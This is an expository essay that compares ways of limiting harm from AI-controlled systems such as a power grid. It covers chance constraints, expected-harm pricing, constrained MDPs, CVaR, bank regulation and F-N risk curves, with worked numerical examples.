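A price on expected harm applies the same standard everywhere. If one agency spends $50 million per expected death prevented and another refuses to spend $5 million, moving money from the first to the second would save more lives at no extra cost. Separate probability limits for each hazard can easily produce such a mismatch, and nobody would notice it from the limits alone.

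The axioms support a price more clearly than they support a cap. Suppose the company must keep expected loss below 0.3 and otherwise picks the more profitable system. Between B and C it picks C, because B's expected loss is 0.5. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the chosen system or a harmless one runs. Expected losses halve to 0.25 for B and 0.1 for C, so both meet the limit and the company picks B. Mixing both options with the same third one has reversed the choice, which violates the independence axiom. A company that maximizes profit minus a price times expected loss never reverses its choice in this way.

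### Decisions over time

Researchers who train AI agents mostly use a cap anyway. Their usual model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. At each step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The state and action determine a reward $r$, a cost $c$ and the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The problem is

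$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight and $d$ is the cap.

The standard method is to choose how often each pair of state and action occurs, because searching through policies directly is awkward. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem becomes a *linear program*, with a linear objective and linear constraints. Computers solve linear programs efficiently when there aren't too many states. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) sets out a version for long-run averages, where each frequency is a share of time.

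For example, suppose each day on the grid is either calm or strained. On a calm day the company earns £10,000, nobody loses power, and there is a 10% chance that the next day is strained. On a strained day the AI can either run lean or buy reserve power. Running lean earns £10,000 but causes an expected 1,000 customer-hours of lost power, with a 40% chance that the next day is calm. Buying reserve power leaves no profit for the day, but it causes no harm and raises the chance of a calm next day to 90%. The residents cap the average harm at 100 customer-hours a day.

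Let $x_c$, $x_l$ and $x_r$ be the shares of days that are calm, strained and run lean, and strained with reserve power. With money in thousands of pounds and harm in thousands of customer-hours, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximize}\quad & 10x_c+10x_l+0x_r\\ \text{subject to}\quad & x_c+x_l+x_r=1,\\ & 0.1x_c=0.4x_l+0.9x_r,\\ & x_l\le 0.1,\qquad x_c,x_l,x_r\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

The second constraint makes the grid leave the calm state as often as it returns to it. The third is the cap.

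The solution is $x_c=0.85$, $x_l=0.10$ and $x_r=0.05$, with a profit of £9,500 a day. The AI should therefore run lean on a strained day with probability $0.10/0.15$, or two thirds. Always running lean would earn £10,000 but cause twice the permitted harm, and always buying reserve power would earn only £9,000. The best policy therefore has to randomize, but *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy without randomization. This example has one constraint, and its optimal policy uses one extra action.

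The cap also implies a price of £5 per customer-hour of harm, because raising the cap by one customer-hour would raise the company's best profit by £5. If the company were instead charged £5 per customer-hour, its best profit after the charge would be £9,000. Adding back £5 for each of the 100 customer-hours the cap permits gives £9,500, the same as its best profit under the cap. Altman shows in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that this kind of match holds generally, under suitable conditions.

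But the match is between values, and behaviour can still differ. At any price below £5 the AI always runs lean, at any price above it the AI always buys reserve power, and at exactly £5 it is indifferent. No price alone makes it choose the two-thirds mixture. (A cap on expected frequencies can also lead to plans that stop being optimal partway through, as *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows.)

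The same model can enforce a limit on probability. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set the cost to 1 whenever the system is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost is then the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never below the probability of at least one unsafe step. Capping the expected total at 0.01 therefore ensures that a 1% chance constraint is met, although the cap may be much stricter than necessary. If a grid has a 0.5% chance of a storm that causes ten days of blackouts, the expected number of blackout days is 0.05, which exceeds the cap even though the grid satisfies the chance constraint.

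### Harmless years and rare disasters

B's expected loss is only 0.5 because, on average, a blackout happens in one year out of 200 and the other 199 are harmless. Many people think this is the wrong way to think about safety. Wachi and colleagues note that constraints on expectations concern only "averaged" safety, and Kushwaha and colleagues warn that in medicine, minimizing the expected number of adverse events may not be enough.

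One defence is that people get roughly the average in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* explains that the average result over many independent repetitions is very likely to be close to the expected one. It also points out that many decisions don't repeat like this. Over 30 years, B has an 86% chance of causing no blackout and a 14% chance of causing at least one, so the residents' average loss will be either zero or at least 3.3 a year, not close to the expected 0.5. Running B in a thousand regions would help only if the failures were independent, and copies of the same software may well fail together.

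The axioms are a better defence, since they apply to a single decision. The objection also applies to a chance constraint, because B passes a 1% limit thanks to the same harmless years. A convex harm function seems to answer residents who think the harm of a blackout grows faster than its customer-hours. With squared loss, B's charge is 25 times that of A or C. It doesn't answer residents who care about the worst cases as a group, whatever the size of each loss, and they would have to give up the independence axiom.

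### Putting severity on one scale

Charging for harm requires a number for every outcome, but some outcomes are hard to compare numerically. A resident may be unable to say how many cold homes are as bad as one death in a hospital. This needn't mean that she is indifferent. If she were, adding or removing one cold home would settle the comparison, and it usually doesn't. When it doesn't, her preferences are incomplete, which violates the first axiom.

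A person with incomplete preferences can still rule out some options. The encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility describes economist Robert Aumann's 1962 proposal to represent such a person by a set of utility functions instead of one. On a natural reading, she should reject an option if all of them rank some other option above it. A resident who can say only that her exponent is between 1 and 3 can reject B, because C has less expected harm at every exponent in that range. She can't decide between A and C, which seems right.

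Prices also cause public disputes. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's statistical life at twice an adult's. In a comment quoted in the Federal Register (2026), the economist W. Kip Viscusi replied that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach. Supporters of pricing can say that such disagreements exist anyway and that a price makes them public. An agency that turns down the $30 million barrier when it would prevent two expected deaths has valued each at less than $15 million, whether or not it publishes a figure.

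A harder problem is that the axioms give each resident her own harm function. They provide no way to compare one resident's units with another's, so a town can't derive a common price from the axioms.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

If harm has no upper limit, a remote possibility can outweigh everything else. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10 billion adds 10 to expected loss, more than the expected losses of A, B and C combined. Nobody can check whether the chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion, yet the choice of system would depend on it.

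Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* defines it for gains as the view that a tiny probability of a sufficiently larger gain is always better than a sure gain, even though it will almost certainly yield nothing. The equivalent for harms is the view that it is always better to accept a certain harm than a tiny probability of a sufficiently larger one.

Losses on a power grid have a natural limit, since a region with a million customers can lose at most 8.76 billion customer-hours in a year, or 876,000 on the scale used for $L$. A one-in-a-billion chance of that maximum loss adds less than 0.001 to expected loss, but it adds about 767 to expected squared loss, compared with 50 for B's blackouts. So using a convex function to address the complaint about rare disasters makes this problem much worse.

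The usual remedy is to bound the harm function, which the ban on unbounded specifications in guaranteed-safe AI would require anyway. But capping losses at 20 reduces B's expected harm from 0.5 to 0.1 and makes B rank as the safest of the three systems. Another remedy, dating from the eighteenth century, is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, but then someone has to choose the threshold.

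Every option may have uncomfortable implications. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that every theory of risky choice must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory gives up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Unbounded expected harm is reckless. A chance constraint looks timid, since a 1% limit rejects a system with a 1.01% chance of a violation no matter how much good the system would do.

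## The case for limiting the average of the worst outcomes

A 1% chance constraint doesn't account for the size of system B's rare blackout, and expected harm averages the blackout with 199 harmless years. A limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) applies to the average over only the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, which reflects the size of the blackout and leaves out most of the harmless years. Supporters of CVaR also value how it treats combined risks and the protection it gives against errors in the world model.

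### A formula that finds the worst outcomes by itself

To compute CVaR from its definition, one has to find where the worst share of outcomes begins. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved a formula that skips this step:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_b\Big\{\,b+\frac{1}{\alpha}E[\max(L-b,0)]\Big\}.$$

It can be read as the company setting aside a reserve $b$ against blackouts. Each unit of reserve costs 1, and each unit of loss beyond the reserve costs $1/\alpha$, or 20 if $\alpha$ is 5%. CVaR is the lowest total expected cost the company can achieve by choosing $b$.

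The cheapest reserve is the value-at-risk. An extra unit of reserve costs 1 and saves $1/\alpha$ whenever the loss exceeds $b$, so on average it saves $P(L>b)/\alpha$. The company gains by adding to the reserve while $P(L>b)$ is above $\alpha$, and it should stop once that probability falls to $\alpha$ or less. The smallest $b$ with $P(L>b) \le \alpha$ is, by definition, the value-at-risk.

For system B and the worst 5%, a reserve between 0 and 100 costs

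$$b+20\times0.005\times(100-b)=10+0.9b.$$

The cheapest choice is $b=0$, so B's value-at-risk is 0 and its CVaR is 10, as before. For the worst 0.1%, the cost is $500-4b$, which is lowest when the company reserves the full 100, so both measures equal 100. At a share of exactly 0.5%, every reserve from 0 to 100 costs the same, and the value-at-risk is the smallest of these, 0.

Because the reserve $b$ is one more number to choose, a computer can search for the best design and the best reserve together. This is why people often use CVaR as a convex substitute for a chance constraint.

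Rockafellar and Uryasev's first proof assumed that no single loss value has a positive probability. Systems A, B and C all violate this assumption, as does any simulation with a finite number of scenarios. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the method to such cases, where the worst share may include only part of a scenario's probability.

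*Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) illustrates this with six equally likely scenarios. Suppose the losses are 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the residents want the average of the worst five twelfths. The two worst scenarios make up four twelfths, so the average also includes half of the scenario that loses 40, which gives $(2\times60+2\times50+40)/5=52$. Leaving that scenario out would give 55, and including all of it would give 50. For system B, averaging only the losses strictly above the value-at-risk would give 100 instead of the correct 10.

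### Adding systems together

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure *coherent* if it has all of them. For losses, they are:

- *Monotonicity*: if one system loses at least as much as another in every situation, its measured risk is at least as high.
- *Subadditivity*: the measured risk of two systems together is at most the sum of their separate risks.
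- *Translation equivariance*: adding a certain loss of 3 raises the measured risk by 3.
- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling every loss doubles the measured risk, and the same goes for other factors.

CVaR, expected harm and the worst possible loss are all coherent risk measures. Value-at-risk isn't, because it can violate subadditivity. *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) describes expected harm as perhaps too "feeble" and the worst possible loss as very conservative.

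For example, suppose two independent systems each lose 100 with probability 0.8% and otherwise lose nothing. Each passes a 1% limit on the probability of any loss. The probability that at least one loses 100 is $1-0.992^2$, or 1.59%, so the pair doesn't pass. A company whose system failed the test could exploit this by splitting it into two parts and getting each certified separately.

The worst-1% average is 80 for each system. For the pair, the worst 1% of outcomes includes a 0.0064% chance of losing 200, and the rest are losses of 100, so the average is about 101, which is less than the sum of 160. If the two systems always failed together, the pair's average would be exactly 160. A regulator who limits each system's average to 80 therefore knows that the pair's average is at most 160, even without knowing how the failures are related.

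The union bound lets chance constraints on separate systems be combined. If two systems each have a tolerance of 0.5%, the chance that either one violates its limit is at most 1%. But the bound doesn't help with losses that cross the threshold only when added up. Suppose ten districts each lose 4 in a storm that arrives in 2% of years. With a threshold of 5, no district ever exceeds it, yet the region loses 40 in each storm. The worst-1% average is 4 for each district and 40 for the region, so limits on the districts' averages also limit the region's.

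Critics of subadditivity also point out that, in banking, it can let two firms hold less capital after a merger than they held separately. *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* (2008) shows that the reduction can be large enough for the merger to increase the risk of losses the capital doesn't cover. Subadditivity also doesn't account for changes in how two systems behave once they are joined. If engineers connect two power grids, a fault in one may bring down the other, and the combined loss is then no longer the sum of the two original losses. Assessing the connected grid would require a new world model.

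### A guard against a mistaken world model

CVaR has a second interpretation, which may be the best argument for using it in AI safety. Suppose an adversary can change the probabilities in the world model. It may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/\alpha$, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. CVaR is the highest expected harm that the adversary can produce. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give this as

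$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\sup_{\xi}\,E[\xi L]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\xi\le\frac1\alpha,\quad E[\xi]=1,$$

where $\xi$ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies each outcome's probability.

With a share of 5%, the factor is at most 20. The adversary can raise the probability of B's blackout from 0.5% to 10%, for an expected harm of 10, and the probability of C's from 2% to 40%, for an expected harm of 4. A's small outages already have a probability of 50%, so the adversary can only raise it to 100%, for an expected harm of 2. These expected harms equal the worst-5% averages of B, C and A.

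So if no outcome is more than 20 times as likely in reality as in the model, the true expected harm is at most the worst-5% average the engineers calculated. If they estimate the chance of B's blackout at 0.5% and it is really 3%, B's expected harm is 3, which is six times their estimate but still well below 10.

The inventors of chance constraints stopped treating the weather as an opponent. CVaR assumes an opponent again, but one who can only change the probabilities within limits set by $\alpha$. Bengio and his colleagues' guardrail is similar in that it uses the most alarming forecast from any plausible theory, but its set of plausible theories depends on the data, while CVaR's set of alternative probabilities depends only on $\alpha$. Rockafellar's slides show that every coherent measure is a worst-case expected harm over some set of alternative probabilities. For expected harm itself,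 the set contains only the original model.

This protection has gaps. The adversary can't introduce a kind of failure that the engineers never thought of, because multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero, and those failures may be the ones to worry about most. It also can't make a blackout longer than it is in the model. The guarantee covers the true expected harm but not the true average of the worst 5%, which for B would be 60 if the blackout had a probability of 3%.

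### When CVaR is expected harm in other units

People often choose CVaR because they want to be stricter about catastrophes than expected harm would be. For a system that rarely causes any harm, they may not get what they want. If the total probability of harm is at most $\alpha$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\frac{E[L]}{\alpha}.$$

This is because the worst share $\alpha$ then contains every harmful outcome, and any other outcomes in it are harmless, so the losses in it add up to $E[L]$. In the reserve formula, this is the case where a reserve of zero gives the minimum.

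For such systems, CVaR and expected harm always give the same ranking. A cap of 3 on the worst-5% average is equivalent to a cap of 0.15 on expected harm, and a price of £1 per unit of CVaR is equivalent to a price of £20 per unit of expected harm. Two residents who disagree about which measure to use are therefore disagreeing about how strict the limit should be.

Suppose one system loses 1 with probability 1%, and another loses 100 with probability 0.01%. Both have an expected harm of 0.01 and an average loss of 0.2 over the worst 5% of outcomes. Switching from expected harm to CVaR at the 5% level therefore doesn't help someone who is especially afraid of the larger loss. CVaR distinguishes the two systems only when it averages over less than the worst 1% of outcomes. Over the worst 0.1%, the average loss is 1 for the first system and 10 for the second.

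The table shows how the share affects the three grid systems.

| Worst share | System A | System B | System C | Order from safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (expected harm) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | C, B, A |
| 15% | 2 | 3.3 | 1.3 | C, A, B |
| 5% | 2 | 10 | 4 | A, C, B |
| 1% | 2 | 50 | 10 | A, C, B |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100 | 10 | A, C, B |

B and C stay in the same order throughout the table. Only A changes position relative to them, because it causes harm every other year, which is more often than any share below 50%. If an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing any harm, then limiting the average of the worst outcomes at any share in the table amounts to limiting expected harm, and it would be clearer to write the requirement that way.

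### A probability that takes account of severity

Some residents may like the threshold and probability in a chance constraint but still want severity to count. They could use the *buffered probability of exceedance*, which Rockafellar and the engineer Johannes Royset introduced in 2010 to assess the failure of structures. It is the share of worst outcomes whose average equals the threshold $t$. This reverses CVaR, which fixes the share and computes the average, much as value-at-risk reverses a chance constraint.

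With a threshold of 5, B's buffered probability is 10%, because its worst 10% of outcomes lose $0.5/0.10=5$ on average. C's is 4%, and A's is zero because A never loses more than 2. The ordinary probability of exceeding 5 is 0.5% for B and 2% for C, so the two measures rank B and C in opposite orders. If B's blackout were twice as large, its buffered probability would double to 20%, but its ordinary probability would stay at 0.5%.

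The buffered probability is never lower than the ordinary probability of exceeding the threshold $t$. The outcomes above $t$ average more than $t$, so the buffered probability must also count some milder outcomes to bring the average down to $t$. Requiring a buffered probability of at most 5% is the same as requiring the worst 5% of outcomes to average at most $t$, so it also satisfies the 5% chance constraint.

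A buffered probability is easy to misread, however. B's 10% isn't the frequency of any event. Residents might take it to mean a serious blackout every ten years, when they would have one about every 200 years. The measure also depends on the scale of harm, so it lacks one of the main advantages of an ordinary probability limit.

### Why bank regulators changed their rule

The best-known switch from a probability limit to CVaR took place in banking. Banks must hold capital to cover trading losses, and from the 1990s, those that used their own risk models calculated it from value-at-risk at 1%. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) proposed replacing this with the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes, which bankers call 97.5% expected shortfall. The committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, was responding to the financial crisis, when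 banks had too little capital to absorb their trading losses. It said value-at-risk didn't capture "tail risk" and had given banks an incentive to take on more of it.

A bank might sell insurance that earns a small premium almost every time but loses 100 with probability 0.5%. Ignoring the premium, its value-at-risk at 1% is zero, so this business requires no extra capital. If the possible loss doubles to 200, value-at-risk remains zero, but the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes rises from 20 to 40. Sarykalin and colleagues give the real example of "naked" options, where the seller has a very small chance of an extremely high loss that value-at-risk may miss.

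The new rule mainly affects portfolios with rare, unusually large losses and matters much less for ordinary ones. If losses follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, value-at-risk at 1% is 2.33 standard deviations and the average of the worst 2.5% is 2.34.

This seems to be evidence against chance constraints in other fields too, because a power grid operator under a 1% limit has the same incentive to put its risk where the rule doesn't measure it. It is weaker evidence that CVaR works well in practice. The mathematician Paul Embrechts objected, in *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant*, that regulators couldn't properly check the new measure against past results.

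The change has also been slow to take effect. The committee published the final standard in January 2016, and national supervisors were to implement it by January 2019, according to the Financial Stability Institute's *Revised market risk framework* (FSI, 2017). In May 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that the American version still had no deadline. The worst-2.5% average applies directly only to banks that use their own models, although the committee also used it to calibrate the standard formula for the others. In November, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that a planned reform would probably persuade only a few more banks to use their own models.

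### Robots and control systems

Engineers face a similar choice when they check that a robot or a drainage system will stay within safe limits. Chapman and colleagues describe two common approaches. Robust methods assume that disturbances such as wind or rain stay within fixed bounds and take the worst possible values within them. Stochastic methods assign probabilities to the disturbances and compute the chance that the system stays safe. Chapman and colleagues point out that disturbances aren't necessarily adversarial, and that the probability of a harmful outcome doesn't necessarily indicate its severity.

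A delivery robot might be required to stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. Under a chance constraint, passing at 98 centimetres and knocking someone over count as the same violation. Chapman and colleagues would instead measure how far the robot goes past the limit at each moment, take the largest value over the trip, and average it over the worst share of trips. A starting position is safe if some way of controlling the robot keeps this average below a chosen level.

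The average is hard to compute exactly, so they derive an upper bound. If $g_t$ is the extent of the violation at time $t$ and $\gamma$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses, a bound of this kind is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big(\max_t g_t\Big)\le\frac1\gamma\log\Big(\frac1\alpha\,E\Big[\sum_t e^{\gamma g_t}\Big]\Big).$$

The method works because a sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term, and because the CVaR of a nonnegative quantity is at most its average divided by $\alpha$. Since the share $\alpha$ appears only outside the expectation, engineers can solve a single decision problem for a given $\gamma$ and get a bound for every share. This is convenient if the people who set the requirement haven't agreed on a share. Any starting position that passes is safe by the definition above, but the method may also reject some safe positions. Chapman and colleagues demonstrate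 it on a temperature system and a stormwater system.

### Is the share arbitrary?

The choice of $\alpha$ can change which system ranks as safest. In the table, A goes from most dangerous to safest as the share falls from 100% to 5%. Limiting CVaR requires choosing both $\alpha$ and a cap, so it might seem more arbitrary than limiting expected harm, which requires only a cap.

The adversary interpretation gives people a way to choose what percentage of outcomes, counting from the worst, to average. They can ask the engineers how far wrong their probabilities might be, instead of asking the residents which percentage they care about. If the probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 20, the percentage should be 5%, and if by a factor of 100, it should be 1%. Engineers will find this question hard to answer for a new kind of AI system, but it is at least about the world model, and past forecasting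 errors are relevant.

CVaR also changes gradually with the share. When the share rises from 0.4% to 0.6%, B's CVaR falls from 100 to 83, while its value-at-risk drops from 100 to zero. The residents can also cap the worst-5% average and the worst-0.1% average separately, or use a weighted mixture of several averages. Rockafellar's slides show that such a mixture is still coherent.

A more serious complaint is that CVaR violates the independence axiom. The average harm in the worst 5% of cases is 2 for A and 4 for C, so a resident who uses this measure prefers A. Now suppose that the system she picks has only a 25% chance of running, and a harmless system runs otherwise. A's average is still 2, but C's falls to 1, so she now prefers C. She can say that this is reasonable because C's blackout now makes up only a tenth of her worst 5%. A supporter of expected harm will answer that the harmless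 system is irrelevant to the choice between A and C. Anyone who cares about the worst cases as a group probably has to accept reversals like this one.

### Can the average be infinite?

For some distributions, large losses are common enough that the average loss is infinite. Suppose the probability of losing more than $x$ is $x^{-k}$ for every $x$ above 1. If $k$ is 1 or less, the average loss over any worst share of outcomes is infinite, so no cap on that average can be met. A chance constraint can still be met, since with $k=1$, for example, the probability of losing more than 100 is 1%.

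This objection applies equally to expected harm, because for losses of zero or more, CVaR is always between $E[L]$ and $E[L]/\alpha$, so one is infinite only if the other is. The objection doesn't apply to a power grid, where losses have a natural limit. There, a one-in-a-billion chance of the largest possible loss adds at most 0.09 to the worst-1% average but about 767 to the expected squared loss, so CVaR is a much safer way to give extra weight to rare disasters than squaring the losses.

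The worst-1% average becomes hard to estimate well before it becomes infinite. With $k=1.1$, value-at-risk at 1% is about 66 and the worst-1% average is about 724. With $k=1.05$, they are about 80 and 1,690. Few engineers could distinguish these two values of $k$ using a few decades of blackout data, yet the worst-1% average more than doubles between them. Sarykalin and colleagues accept that value-at-risk can be the better choice when the model of extreme losses is poor, because it ignores the part of the distribution that people know least about. They also suggest mixing averages over different shares of the worst outcomes, which puts less weight on the extremes.

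## How each rule treats severity beyond the threshold

Suppose engineers discover that system B's blackout would be a hundred times as large as they thought. It would leave all of the region's million customers without power for about four days, instead of 100,000 homes for ten hours. The probability is still 0.5% a year.

| B's loss | Probability of a loss above 5 | Expected harm | Average of the worst 5% | Expected squared loss |
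|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 10 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

With a 1% tolerance, a cap of 0.5 on expected harm and a cap of 10 on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes (CVaR), all three rules allowed B before the discovery. Afterwards, only the chance constraint still allows it. Expected harm and CVaR rise a hundredfold, since B's blackout is rare enough for the worst 5% of outcomes to contain all of its harm. The residents can't fix the chance constraint by choosing a stricter tolerance, because at any tolerance a chance constraint on losses above 5 gives the same result before and after the discovery.

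### Leaving the worst cases uninsured

A limit that doesn't depend on severity can also change what people do. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Basak and Shapiro worked out how a rational investor would behave under such a limit. She maximizes the expected utility of her wealth at a fixed date. The limit requires her wealth then to be above a floor, say 90% of what she started with, with probability at least 99%. Because she can trade continuously, she can in effect buy insurance against any particular state of the market. Insurance that pays out in a deep crash costs the most, because money is scarcest then.

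One chance constraint lets an investor finish below a set floor in at most 1% of cases. If markets do well, she invests much as she would without the limit. If they do moderately badly, her insurance leaves her exactly at the floor. She leaves the worst 1% of cases uninsured because they are the most expensive to insure. Every investor under the same limit makes this choice, however rich or cautious she is. Paying for insurance against moderate losses also leaves her with less money in a crash than an investor with no limit would have.

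Basak and Shapiro compare a limit on the probability that wealth falls below a floor with a limit on the expected amount by which it does, counting losses in expensive states more heavily. Under the expected-loss limit, the investor partly insures the worst cases and ends up with more money in them than an investor with no limit. In many realistic cases, losses in the worst states are two to ten times as large under the probability limit as under the expected-loss limit. The probability limit makes these losses only 1% to 10% larger than they would be with no limit, so the gap arises mostly because the expected-loss limit reduces them.

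Prices move smoothly in Basak and Shapiro's model. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden jumps, which reduce the problem by pushing the investor towards insuring the worst cases too, although an investor who underestimates the jumps will break the limit. Findings on the whole market conflict. Basak and Shapiro find that investors under a probability limit make share prices more volatile in a downturn, while Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, find that such limits tend to reduce volatility, though with an undesirable effect in some cases. These results are all theoretical. Basak and Shapiro suggest that theirs might explain the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but they don't test this. Bank regulators did cite a similar incentive when they replaced value-at-risk.

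The same mechanism can operate outside financial markets. Suppose a power company's grid faces moderate storms in 2% of years and severe storms in 0.5%, and the company can afford to prepare for only one kind. If it prepares for severe storms, severe storms cause a loss of 100 and moderate storms a loss of 10. If it prepares for moderate storms, severe storms cause a loss of 200 and moderate storms a loss of 5.

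| The company prepares for | Probability of a loss above 5 | Expected harm | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe storms | 2.5% | 0.7 | 14 |
| Moderate storms | 0.5% | 1.1 | 22 |

A 1% chance constraint forces the company to prepare for moderate storms rather than severe ones, which raises expected harm by more than half. This happens only when protection against both kinds of storm has to be paid for from the same limited budget. If one measure, such as burying the cables, protected against both, the constraint would not raise expected harm.

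### A limit for every size of accident

Supporters of chance constraints can respond by adding a second limit for more severe harm, as mentioned earlier. If the residents add a 0.1% limit on the probability of losses above 1,000, B passes before the discovery and fails after it. Two limits still leave gaps, since B's loss could grow from 100 to 1,000 without breaking either. With enough limits, the gaps close and the requirement becomes a curve that gives a permitted probability for every size of loss.

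In 1967, the British nuclear engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a curve of this kind to limit how often a reactor might release radioactive iodine, with larger releases permitted less often. Safety engineers now often use *F-N curves*, which plot the frequency $F$ of accidents that kill $N$ or more people against $N$. A regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and a system's curve should in principle stay below it, according to TU Delft's engineering textbook *Safety Standards*.

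The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, published one point on such a line in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from ministers' judgement that the risk from the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites, and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

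To extend the point into a line that covers other sizes of accident, someone has to choose a slope. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for inspectors of chemical sites, limits the frequency of accidents with at least $N$ deaths to $C/N$, so accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. A limit of one in 5,000 per year at $N=50$ gives $C=0.01$. The line then permits an accident with at least one death every 100 years and an accident with at least 1,000 deaths every 100,000 years.

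A line like this also caps expected deaths. An accident that kills $k$ people counts once in each of $F(1), F(2), \dots, F(k)$, which is $k$ times in total. If no accident can kill more than $M$ people, expected deaths per year are therefore

$$D=\sum_{N=1}^{M}F(N).$$

If $F(N)\le C/N$ for every $N$ up to $M$, then

$$D\le C\sum_{N=1}^{M}\frac1N\le C\Big(1+\int_1^M\frac{dx}{x}\Big)=C(1+\ln M).$$

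With $C=0.01$ and $M=1{,}000$, this is about 0.079 deaths a year, and the exact sum is 0.075. HSE puts the limit for expected deaths at 75,000, which matches the exact sum if HSE counted deaths per million years and assumed that no accident could kill more than 1,000 people.

The cap rises slowly with $M$. If one accident could kill all eight billion people on Earth, the cap would be about 0.24 deaths a year, only three times as high. But it has no upper limit as $M$ grows. A steeper line, $C/N^2$, avoids this:

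$$D\le C\Big(1+\int_1^\infty\frac{dx}{x^2}\Big)=2C.$$

A steeper line isn't necessarily stricter. If it passes through HSE's point, $C$ is 0.5. Compared with the shallower line, it requires accidents with 1,000 or more deaths to be 20 times as rare, but it allows a fatal accident every other year and raises the cap on expected deaths from 0.079 to 1.

The argument extends beyond deaths. If a system's probability of exceeding each level of loss is at or below the curve, its expected harm can't be higher than that of a system exactly on the curve. This holds for any harm function that rises with the loss. It also holds for the average loss over the worst outcomes, whatever share of outcomes is averaged. A complete curve therefore protects residents who haven't agreed on a harm function or a share. This seems the best defence of probability limits against the complaint about severity, but a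 curve needs far more numbers than a single tolerance, and the residents would have to negotiate all of them.

### Two failing plants that pass together

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that FN limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. The verdict depends only on the point where a system's curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it.

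A limit line of $1/N$ allows at most $1/N$ accidents a year that kill $N$ or more people. A plant that has 0.011 accidents a year, each killing 100 people, exceeds the limit by 10% at $N=100$ and kills an average of 1.1 people a year. Another plant, which has accidents of every size up to 100 deaths and follows the line exactly, passes even though it kills an average of 5.2 people a year.

The charge of inconsistency applies when a regulator assesses two systems together. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the example of one system with 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people and another with 0.01 accidents a year that each kill 100. Each system just touches the line $1/N$. If two systems are just tolerable, they argue, the pair should be just tolerable under the sum of the two limits, $2/N$. But the pair has 0.11 accidents a year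 with 10 or more deaths, which is only 55% of the 0.2 that the combined line permits. At 100 deaths, it reaches 50% of the limit.

A company could use this to its advantage. If both systems had accidents 10% more often, each would fail the criterion on its own, but the pair would reach about 61% of the combined limit. This can't happen with expected deaths, because they add up exactly. Evans and Verlander therefore prefer to minimize *expected disutility*, the average of a harm function.

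The regulator could instead apply a single line of $1/N$ to the pair. The original two systems, which each pass on their own, would then fail as a pair because they have 0.11 accidents a year at $N=10$ and the line permits 0.1. The result therefore depends on what counts as one system. HSE applies its criterion to a "single major industrial activity", which can be all of one company's chemical plants in one place or an entire railway line that carries dangerous goods.

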